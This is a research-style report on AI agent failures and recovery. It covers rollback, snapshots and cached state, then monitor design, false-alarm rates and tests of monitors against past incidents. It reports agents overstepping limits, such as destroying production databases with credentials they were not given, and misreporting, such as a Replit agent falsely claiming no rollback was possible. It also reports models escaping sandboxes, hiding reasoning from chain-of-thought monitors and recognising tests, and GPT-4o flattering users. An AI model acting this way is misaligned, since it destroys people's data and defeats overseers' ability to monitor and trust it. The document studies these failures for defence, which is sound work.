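Yu and colleagues also got better results by combining rollback with memory. On ScienceWorld, agents using DeepSeek-V3 solved 70.5% of tasks with notes alone, 69.4% with rollback alone and 76.8% with both. The percentages are consistent with 271 tasks, in which case the combination solved 17 more than notes alone. That is about 1.7 standard errors if the runs are independent, so this comparison alone does not rule out chance. The combined system needed about ten extra model calls per task. A version that reviewed progress on a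 fixed schedule rolled back more often but solved only 69%.

The notes leave out claims about the current state because rollback can make them false. If an agent picks up a key and then returns to an earlier point, "the key is in the kitchen" is still useful, but "I have the key" is wrong. Notes can be enough without rollback. On GAIA with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, a method that used only notes solved 52.6% of tasks, while the system that combined notes with rollback solved 50.7%.

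In all these experiments, the agent returned to an earlier state during its own job, in an environment nobody else was using. None tested a repair nine days later in a database containing other people's work.

### Full and incremental snapshots

A full snapshot copies everything each time, while an incremental snapshot copies only the changes since the last one. In the bug-fixing searches that Dong and colleagues measured, each step changed an average of 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the files. For a sandbox with 2 GB in memory and 10 GB of files, 100 full snapshots would take up 1,200 GB. One full snapshot and 99 incremental ones would need about 36 GB:

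12 GB + 99 × (0.122 × 2 GB + 0.00005 × 10 GB) ≈ 36 GB

Nearly all of the added data is memory. The file changes come to only about 50 MB, so a company could keep the files from every step and record memory only at a few important points. It could then recover any version of a script, though not always the program that was running at the time.

Each incremental snapshot depends on the ones before it, so if one is damaged, the later ones may be useless. A long chain of snapshots also takes longer to restore. DeltaBox merges long chains to reduce this delay, and Planarian periodically starts a new chain with a full copy.

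The retailer would have needed even less storage by copying only the affected records. If the script changed 2,000 records of 5 KB each, copies of the earlier versions would take up 10 MB.

### What survives a rollback

A rollback can leave traces of the abandoned work outside the files and database. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write that a complete rollback must also clean up things such as the session history, the agent's long-term memory and the model's cached state. Repairing the retailer's database, for example, would not remove a false note about shared telephone numbers from the agent's memory.

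Cached state is harder to see. As a model reads text, it calculates intermediate values called keys and values, which a server can cache so that the model does not have to process the same text again. If an application deletes a rejected step from its transcript but continues with the same cache, the model still has access to the deleted text through the cached values.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested whether keeping an old cache after cleaning the transcript changes what an agent does. Seven open models had to send a confidential document to an approved recipient. Earlier in the session, a step that the application later rejected had named someone else. Zhang and Yang varied where the name came from and how strongly the text promoted it, which gave nine cases per model and 63 in all. They ran each case twice with the same final input, once with the old cache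 and once with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript.

The models sent the document to the wrong recipient in 25 of the 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. When the researchers replaced the name in the rejected text with neutral text of the same length, all 25 errors disappeared, so the deleted content had caused them. Two of the smaller models failed in all nine of their cases, while three models, including the largest, did not fail in any.

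The problem affects only applications that keep a session's cache after a rollback. Some servers reuse cached values only for text in the new request, so they are not affected. Zhang and Yang could not determine what happens inside commercial services that hide their caches.

An auditor could easily miss this cause, because the name appears in neither the transcript nor the exact text of the last request. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend that each rollback record identify the cache and session as well as the restored files. They planted faults in 120 artificial runs, and their full records led to the right step in 98% of them, compared with 65% without the fields for approvals and caches. They designed both the faults and the records, so results on real failures may be worse.

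### Repeated actions and expired permissions

Suppose the retailer's agent pays a refund at 10:05 and engineers then restore it to a checkpoint from 10:00. The agent has no record of the refund and may pay it again. *ACRFence* (2026) describes preventing this with a separate log of irreversible tool calls. If the restored agent makes the same call, it receives the stored reply and the action is not repeated. If the call differs in substance, such as in the amount or recipient, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the job. A language model decides whether two calls are equivalent, so it could make mistakes. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a system called Crab also uses stored responses to stop a restored agent from repeating completed actions.

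An old checkpoint may also contain permissions that have since expired or been revoked, and resuming from it can restore them. Some may have been revoked as part of the response to the failure. If the retailer removes the agent's write access on 10 March and then restores its settings from 1 March, the agent can change customer records again. The system should check each permission against the current rules before the agent resumes. *Agent libOS* (2026) does this when it starts a new branch from a checkpoint, dropping permissions that have expired or been revoked.

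### Restoring without destroying the evidence

Engineers want to restore a service quickly, but doing so can overwrite the evidence of what went wrong. If the retailer restores an earlier copy of its database over the damaged one, it loses the only complete record of the merges. Systems built for speed may also routinely delete evidence. DeltaBox discards checkpoints that its search can no longer reach, which would include failed attempts that an auditor might want to see.

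The audit log must be stored outside the state that a rollback restores. Shah and Kathrotia keep the log and the record of active approvals in a store that the agent cannot modify. Agent libOS preserves its audit records and its list of external effects when it restores a checkpoint.

The retailer can protect both the evidence and the service by working in this order:

1. **Isolate.** Stop the nightly script and withdraw the agent's write access, but leave the machine running, because switching it off would erase its memory. Orders can continue if they do not depend on the damaged records.
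2. **Preserve a copy.** Save the damaged database, the script, the agent's memory, the logs and the state of any running programs. Anchor a hash of the copy outside the company.
3. **Restore.** Separate the 412 customers' records on a test copy first, then apply the same repair to the live database. Remove the agent's false note and rebuild any cached model state.
4. **Verify.** Check that all 8,300 orders are still there, that each affected customer has the right record, and that no withdrawn permission has returned. Compare the result with the 1 March backup and the later order log, not just with another restored copy.
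5. **Resume.** Issue new permissions, run the corrected script on a small sample, and have a person review the proposed merges before it changes the live records.

Preserving a copy of the damaged state delays the repair, which matters if the fault is still doing harm. Isolating the script makes the delay much less harmful, because the damage stops growing once the script can no longer run. If the company already takes incremental snapshots, it can save the damaged state quickly and investigate the copy while engineers repair the live system. It should exempt that snapshot from automatic deletion, because a tool that keeps only the last 20 checkpoints could delete it before the investigation ends.

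## Tests of monitors that catch an action before or after it happens

A monitor might have spared the retailer most of this repair, but how much damage a monitor can prevent depends on when it looks.

| Position | What the monitor sees | Delay for the agent | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a tool call runs | The request, the history so far and the proposed action | Every checked action has to wait | The action itself |
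| Just after a tool call | The result as well | Little or none | Later steps, and lasting damage if someone can reverse the action |
| Offline, over stored transcripts | The whole run, and other runs to compare it with | None | Only a repetition |

In the customer case, a monitor that checked each tool call on 1 March could have stopped the agent from scheduling the script, but it would have had to assess the script before any records were merged. A monitor that ran just after the first night could have compared the merged records with their earlier versions, halted the script and reversed the merges, with at most about 900 later orders to check. An offline monitor that processed the transcript a week later could only have alerted the company that the records needed repair.

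Checking actions before they run slows the agent. If each check takes half a second, a run with 40 tool calls takes 20 seconds longer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to reduce the delay. Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask its user to approve most commands, and in auto mode another model makes that decision. Reading files and editing files inside the user's project skip the check. For other actions, the checking model first gives a one-word answer and reasons at length only if that answer flags the action.

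Offline monitoring can cover far more material. After its models carried out attacks during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic searched about 481 million stored transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. One of the four happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August because an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had not covered it.

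### Rules, statistics and models

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules, such as "no script may change more than 50 customer records without approval". A rule is fast, and an auditor can see why it fired, but it misses anything its author did not foresee.

Statistical anomaly detection estimates what is normal and flags large departures from it. A common measure is z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is today's value, μ the usual average and σ the usual spread (the standard deviation). If the retailer normally merges 20 records a night with a standard deviation of 5, a night with 220 merges has a z of 40. But the retailer had asked for a large merge, so its staff would probably have expected the alarm and dismissed it, and they could not have told from the count whether the merges were right.

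A language model can judge what an action means and whether the user's request covers it. It may read the actions alone or together with the chain of thought. It costs more to run than a rule, and its errors are harder to predict.

*Parallax* (2026), which proposes a security design for agents, tested its system on 50 legitimate actions from ordinary software work. Fixed rules and simple heuristics blocked none of them, but the strictest setting, which also ran a trained classifier on every type of action, blocked 18. The classifier caused 14 of those errors because it had been trained to recognise malicious instructions in text and misclassified ordinary commands. The result for the rules and heuristics is still weak evidence, since with no errors in 50 actions their true false-alarm rate could be almost 6%.

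### The base-rate problem

Even a much lower false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who answer the alarms. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day.

If p is the share of calls that are harmful, c the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless calls that it wrongly flags, then:

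Share of alarms that are genuine = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The result here is 0.9%. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking the day's 1,009 alarms takes 84 hours, which is full-time work for about 11 people.

Catching all 10 harmful calls would raise the share of alarms that are genuine to only 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave only about 100 false alarms and raise that share to 8%. When harm is rare, most of the improvement has to come from reducing false alarms.

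A second check on the flagged calls can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, about 9 true and 20 false alarms remain, so about 30% of the remaining alarms are true. This works only if the second check does not make the same mistakes as the first.

Reducing a monitor's false alarms usually means it misses more harm. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, repeatedly adjusted a monitor that detects cheating in AISI's tests to reduce false alarms. It then used cases that people had found by hand to estimate how much cheating the monitor missed. AISI treats the monitor's counts as a minimum.

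### Published error rates

Auto mode has the same trade-off. Anthropic tested auto mode's two stages on real tool calls by its own employees, real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls wrongly blocked (10,000 calls) | Real overreaching actions missed (52 actions) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
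| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

At a million calls a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean about 4,000 wrongly blocked calls. That is tolerable because the agent receives a reason for each block and usually finds another way to do the job. Auto mode alerts a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If nobody is available, it ends the run.

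The 17% miss rate is probably 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

The monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the monitor to a bad decision, and removes the tools' results because they may contain hostile instructions. Including both made the monitor worse at catching overreaching actions. The monitor missed the fewest of these actions when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

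In the customer case, auto mode would probably have flagged the nightly schedule, because its default rules cover scheduled jobs and the user had asked only for a merge. It would not have seen the outdated wiki page, so it would have had little chance of detecting that the merge rule was wrong. If the user had approved the schedule, the same script would still have run.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which researchers replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 requests. They were working in a test environment, and people may be more careful with their own code. Still, real users approve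 97% of requests, so asking a person to confirm every action is a weak safeguard.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also inserted artificial attacks into real coding runs. Anthropic strengthened the monitor after seeing some of them, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The August figures include no new false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether the stronger monitor also blocks more harmless work.

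Anthropic also compared real sessions, using only those its safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tested attacks that hide instructions in websites and other outside content, and the results give a rough idea of how much a monitor adds. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time when the model had full access, and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even without auto mode, so the test shows little about how much auto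 mode helped.

Outside testers got much worse results on deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, they ran auto mode through 128 scenarios that varied in how many things an action would affect and how risky it was. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Some of the missed actions never reached the monitor, but even in the category it was supposed to check, it missed 70% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. The scenarios were harder than everyday work, and the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model. A company whose staff give vague instructions can still expect a higher miss rate than the 17% in Anthropic's own test.

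### Testing monitors on past incidents

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught three of its four incidents. None of these monitors had been running in the exercises.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live blocking monitor, built after the incidents | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Auto mode | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 7% | Denied 55% |
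| Offline monitor that reads the reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably missed the incident | Caught, but only because the model wrote about the harm | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a live monitor that looks for agents that try to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

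The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's chain of thought kept describing the internet as simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. In the internal research model's case, however, the monitor probably raised an alarm only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. Auto mode, which does not read the reasoning, denied few of that model's actions. A company therefore has good reason to run one monitor on the actions alone and another that also reads the reasoning.

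Auto mode stops a run after 20 denials, so a low denial rate matters less than it otherwise would. But at 7%, an agent would reach that limit after about 286 checked actions on average, and it could do serious harm before then. Anthropic suspects the rate was so low because the run looked like an ordinary security exercise, which auto mode had instructions to allow.

Anthropic's classifiers for cyber misuse would have blocked all three incidents, but they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. They would also have blocked legitimate exercises, which is why evaluators switch them off. When the researchers scored only the actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript.

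OpenAI similarly says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the automatic reviewer in Codex, its coding agent, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

Both companies' results show that the gaps in their monitoring mattered. OpenAI had aimed its chain-of-thought monitoring mainly at coding agents used by its staff, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. But a retrospective test is weaker evidence than a prospective one, in which a company fixes the monitor and its alarm threshold before the incidents happen. Engineers who know what went wrong can build a monitor that catches it but misses the next kind of failure. A monitor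 that flagged every run would also pass a test of only known incidents. OpenAI's statement gives no false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how many other alerts the security team would have received that day.

A stored transcript is also fixed, whereas a live agent would have reacted to being blocked. Anthropic examined this with a few reruns, in which Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target. Even a correct alarm prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. OpenAI's security tools raised genuine alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the evaluations continued after the first and resumed two days after the second.

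A prospective test would plant harmful actions in new work without telling the staff on duty, then count the misses and false alarms and measure how long it took someone to stop the agent. Apollo's tests on unseen attacks come closer to this, though they tested the monitor without the staff.

### What follows an alarm

OpenAI has since set time limits for responding to alarms. Its monitors are meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alarms, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

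Under the pausing rule, staff no longer need proof of harm before they stop a run. The rule will interrupt some sound evaluations, but these can usually resume, and a break-in cannot be undone. Even so, if the notification and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, an agent making one tool call every ten seconds could make 360 more calls in that hour. The most harmful kinds of action therefore need a monitor that blocks them before they happen.

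People can also dismiss correct alarms. When Anthropic used automated monitors to look for faulty training exercises, human reviewers rejected some correct flags as false positives, so the faulty exercises stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for each true one may well expect the next to be false. An audit record should therefore include each alarm, who dismissed it and why, so that an auditor can tell whether the monitor failed or people ignored it.

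### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Monitors that read the chain of thought depend on models writing down the reasoning that matters. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the institute that many of the properties that support monitorability were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

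One test used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems estimated to take about 6 minutes. A model may now complete a task that once needed pages of visible reasoning without writing any for a monitor to read.

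Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Because these tests used explicit instructions, they do not show how often models leave content out in ordinary use. An earlier study by OpenAI found that models struggled to control their reasoning text even when told that someone was monitoring it.

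Monitors that see only actions also missed some escapes when the institute asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. Greater skill at escaping may explain part of the rise, because the figure depends on both escaping and going unnoticed. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

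Pachocki and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for part of the trend in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models that predict text better after their initial training can also solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. They call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

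Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes monitors harder to measure, even in advance. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网 also reports.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats monitoring as important both for stopping agents and for understanding incidents afterwards. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend towards harder monitoring will reverse by itself. The retailer's merge rule needed neither concealment nor long reasoning, and a current model could probably write that script with no visible reasoning about shared telephone numbers.

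## Case reports of destroyed data and faulty model releases

When no monitor stops a destructive action, recovery depends on which copies survive and whether anyone can find them. Coding agents deleted one company's live database in July 2025 and another's in April 2026. Both companies recovered their data, but at first each had good reason to think it was permanently lost.

### Replit, July 2025

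Replit sells an agent that builds and runs applications from written requests. Jason Lemkin, an investor who heads the business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an application with it when the agent deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. The warnings were only text in a conversation, and Replit's software did not enforce them. The agent could reach the live data because Replit used a single database for both development and production, which SaaStr's team had not realised.

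The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts on 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin first relayed this claim and then reported that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. Both accounts could be right if Lemkin started the rollback himself, but no published log shows whether he did.

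SaaStr accused the agent of lying, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. That would explain why the agent did not know about the rollback feature, but not why it claimed to have destroyed every version instead of saying that it did not know. Lemkin could have checked the claim himself, because Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that included database changes, as The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out.

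The Stack also noted that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot work out what led to the deletion. In SaaStr's account, the agent "panicked" after seeing empty query results. According to Tom's Hardware, that word came from the agent's own answers when Lemkin questioned it afterwards. The agent also told him that it had destroyed "months of work", which seems inconsistent with a nine-day-old application.

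Within 72 hours, Masad announced separate databases for development and real use, easier restoration, access to documentation for the agent, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. Replit's current documentation describes a rollback that leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects it. Users must restore the production database, which holds the live data, separately. This protects valid orders from a rollback intended only for the code. But a user who relied on the 2025 guide could restore the code and leave the damaged data in place.

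### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customers. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database. While the data was still missing, founder Jer Crane described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the account of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

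According to Crane, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used to test changes, when a login credential failed to match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send instructions to the company's servers. Railway's servers carried out the request immediately, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

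Some later accounts get the credential and the provider wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found and used an AWS key, which would make Amazon the provider. Crane and Abdelwahab both identify the credential as a Railway token and reproduce the command, which contains a Railway address. Crane was publicly blaming Railway at the time and Railway was defending its product, so the facts they agree on are well supported.

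Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane created the token only to manage web domain names and writes that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, including one limited to a single project, but that this one had the widest access available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice clear. On either account, the token could delete the company's data.

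The request also appeared to delete the backups, because Railway kept a customer's routine backups in the same volume as the data. PocketOS's next most recent backup was three months old. Crane restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, the payment company, was still billing recent customers, but they had no accounts in the restored database.

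Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, it still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. A quicker answer would have spared PocketOS and its customers much of the manual reconstruction. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). PocketOS presumably then had to combine the recovered database with the bookings its customers had rebuilt or taken since Friday, though neither account describes this.

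Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their services, already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, but the API did not. Railway has added the same delay to the API and also delays the deletion of backups.

Incident databases can preserve an early account of a failure like this one. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated the day of the recovery, records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". The data was recovered, and Crane's "30+ hours" was how long before his writing the deletion had happened, not how long the outage lasted. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports the recovery but repeats the 30-hour outage. A researcher using the OECD entry to count permanent data losses would wrongly include this incident.

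### Later losses

In July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a spare database that it can wipe, but the agent gave it the address of the live one. The command emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from an outdated description that omitted two of the tables. A few minutes later, the agent stopped and reported, without being asked, that it had destroyed the database.

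A case from Sweden may not involve AI. On 14 October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a newspaper report in which unnamed sources blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished edit of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown. It later attributed the loss to human error and a failed backup, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026), and denied that an agent was responsible, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). No server log has been published, so outsiders have only the anonymous claim and a denial from TV4, which has an interest in the outcome.

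On 4 November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, says that Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

| Case | What the owner lost | Published evidence | Surviving copies | Recovery |
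|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | 1,206 executive records and over 1,196 company profiles | Parts of the chat with the agent | Replit's stored versions | Recovered; Lemkin reported it on 18 July, the day he posted about the loss |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The live database and its routine backups | The deletion command and the agent's later explanation | Railway's off-site backups, and a copy three months old | All data, about three days later |
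| Personal website, July 2026 | Nearly 130 catalogue entries, 21 page configurations, user accounts and reviews | The developer's post and the agent's messages | Backups and other sources | Most of the data; time not reported |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 (broadcaster denies AI involvement) | The finished edit of a season | Statements only | Raw footage | Edit not recovered; premiere moved to 2027 |
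| Baude, November 2026 | A syllabus and a year of lecture notes | Claude's messages | Dropbox's earlier versions | Files recovered within about two days |

### Backups, approvals and confessions

A backup is much less useful if the agent can delete it with the same credential as the original. PocketOS's routine backups would have helped if someone had damaged a few records, but they disappeared from view along with the volume. Its data survived because Railway had another copy that the agent could not immediately delete with the customer's token. Baude's files survived for a similar reason. A copy on the same computer may not be separate from the original. Cross also describes a September 2026 case in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real project files even though the user had told it to change only a test copy. A directory junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another,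 led it to misjudge where the test copy ended.

A backup stored far away can still be unreliable. TV4 apparently had a backup system, and it failed. The only good evidence that a backup works is a successful restoration, preferably in a test before anyone needs the backup.

In the Replit, PocketOS and personal website cases, no separate system or person had to approve the destructive command. Lemkin had given instructions in capital letters, and Crane says PocketOS and Cursor had given the agent written rules against destructive commands, but neither worked as an approval step. An approval step also has to cover destructive commands whose names sound harmless. The command that emptied the personal website's database is named as a comparison, so a rule requiring approval only for commands called "delete" would not have stopped it. An account with read-only access to the live database would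 have.

Railway's 48-hour delay may work better than another confirmation message, since paid testers in Anthropic's experiment seldom refused a clearly dangerous command. A delay gives users time to notice that data is missing, even if they were not paying attention when the request was made. This works for a missing database, which people notice within minutes, but it would not have helped the retailer, whose script damaged records for nine days before a clerk found the fault.

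In several of these cases, people treated the agent's own explanation as evidence. Crane presented the agent's answer as proof "on the record" that it had broken its rules. An auditor could check some of the answer's claims by reading the user's messages to see whether anyone had asked for a deletion, and the tool calls to see whether the agent had read Railway's documentation. But the agent also wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It gave this reason only when Crane asked afterwards, and testing it would require resampling from the point just before the deletion.

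An agent's false statement about recovery can do more harm than a false explanation of its motive. If Lemkin had accepted that the data was gone and started re-entering it, he might never have tried the rollback. The agent on the personal website correctly reported the damage at once, which presumably helped the owner. When an agent says it has destroyed something, there is therefore good reason to stop work and investigate. If it also says that nothing can be recovered, that is a reason to check with the provider and avoid overwriting anything until the provider answers.

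The owners and providers also use these accounts to argue about blame. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Abdelwahab's article promotes Railway's own tools for agents. The Stack suggested that Lemkin should have read the manual. All of them may be partly right, because a token with narrower permissions, a delayed deletion or an agent that asked before deleting could each have prevented the PocketOS loss.

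### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

An AI company can also release a faulty model, in which case the errors are spread across millions of conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw the GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this sequence:

- **24–25 April.** OpenAI released the update in stages, then watched early usage and feedback for two days.
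- **27 April.** By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem.
- **28 April.** OpenAI began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI attributed the fault to the way it had combined several training changes. During training, a model learns to give answers that reward signals score highly. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

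Several of OpenAI's checks before the release failed to stop it. Its standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. Those given the new version seemed to like it. This was weak evidence of quality because people often like flattery, and a training signal based on the same kind of reaction had probably helped to cause the fault. The retailer's agent made a similar mistake when it tested its script against the rule that the script already used.

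Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the test results and user reactions were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the measurements look good. An auditor would therefore want a record of the testers' doubts and who overruled them, as well as the test scores.

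### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Withdrawing a model does not fix a fault in the servers that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate faults that made some of Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025.

| Fault | Models and requests affected | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | 5 August | 4 September, with the fix reaching other platforms later |
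| Misconfigured servers sometimes produced stray foreign characters or obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; share not published | 25 August | 2 September |
| A fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs for the chips, sometimes made the model lose its most probable next token | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; share not published | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

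A small share of requests can affect many people. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). In practice, the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so the errors were not independent, and some people got a long run of worse answers while others noticed nothing.

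The pattern was hard to identify because the faults overlapped and affected different models and platforms at different rates. The first fault became much worse on 29 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the company did not immediately connect them with the change. Its tests had also missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task, which a test that scores only the final result would record as a success.

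The compiler fault was particularly difficult to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether engineers had debugging tools enabled. A temporary fix from December 2024 had hidden the fault until August, when engineers removed the fix because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there too, as a precaution.

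Privacy rules slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not look at many of the bad answers. The company plans to build debugging tools that preserve privacy and to run quality tests continuously on the live systems.

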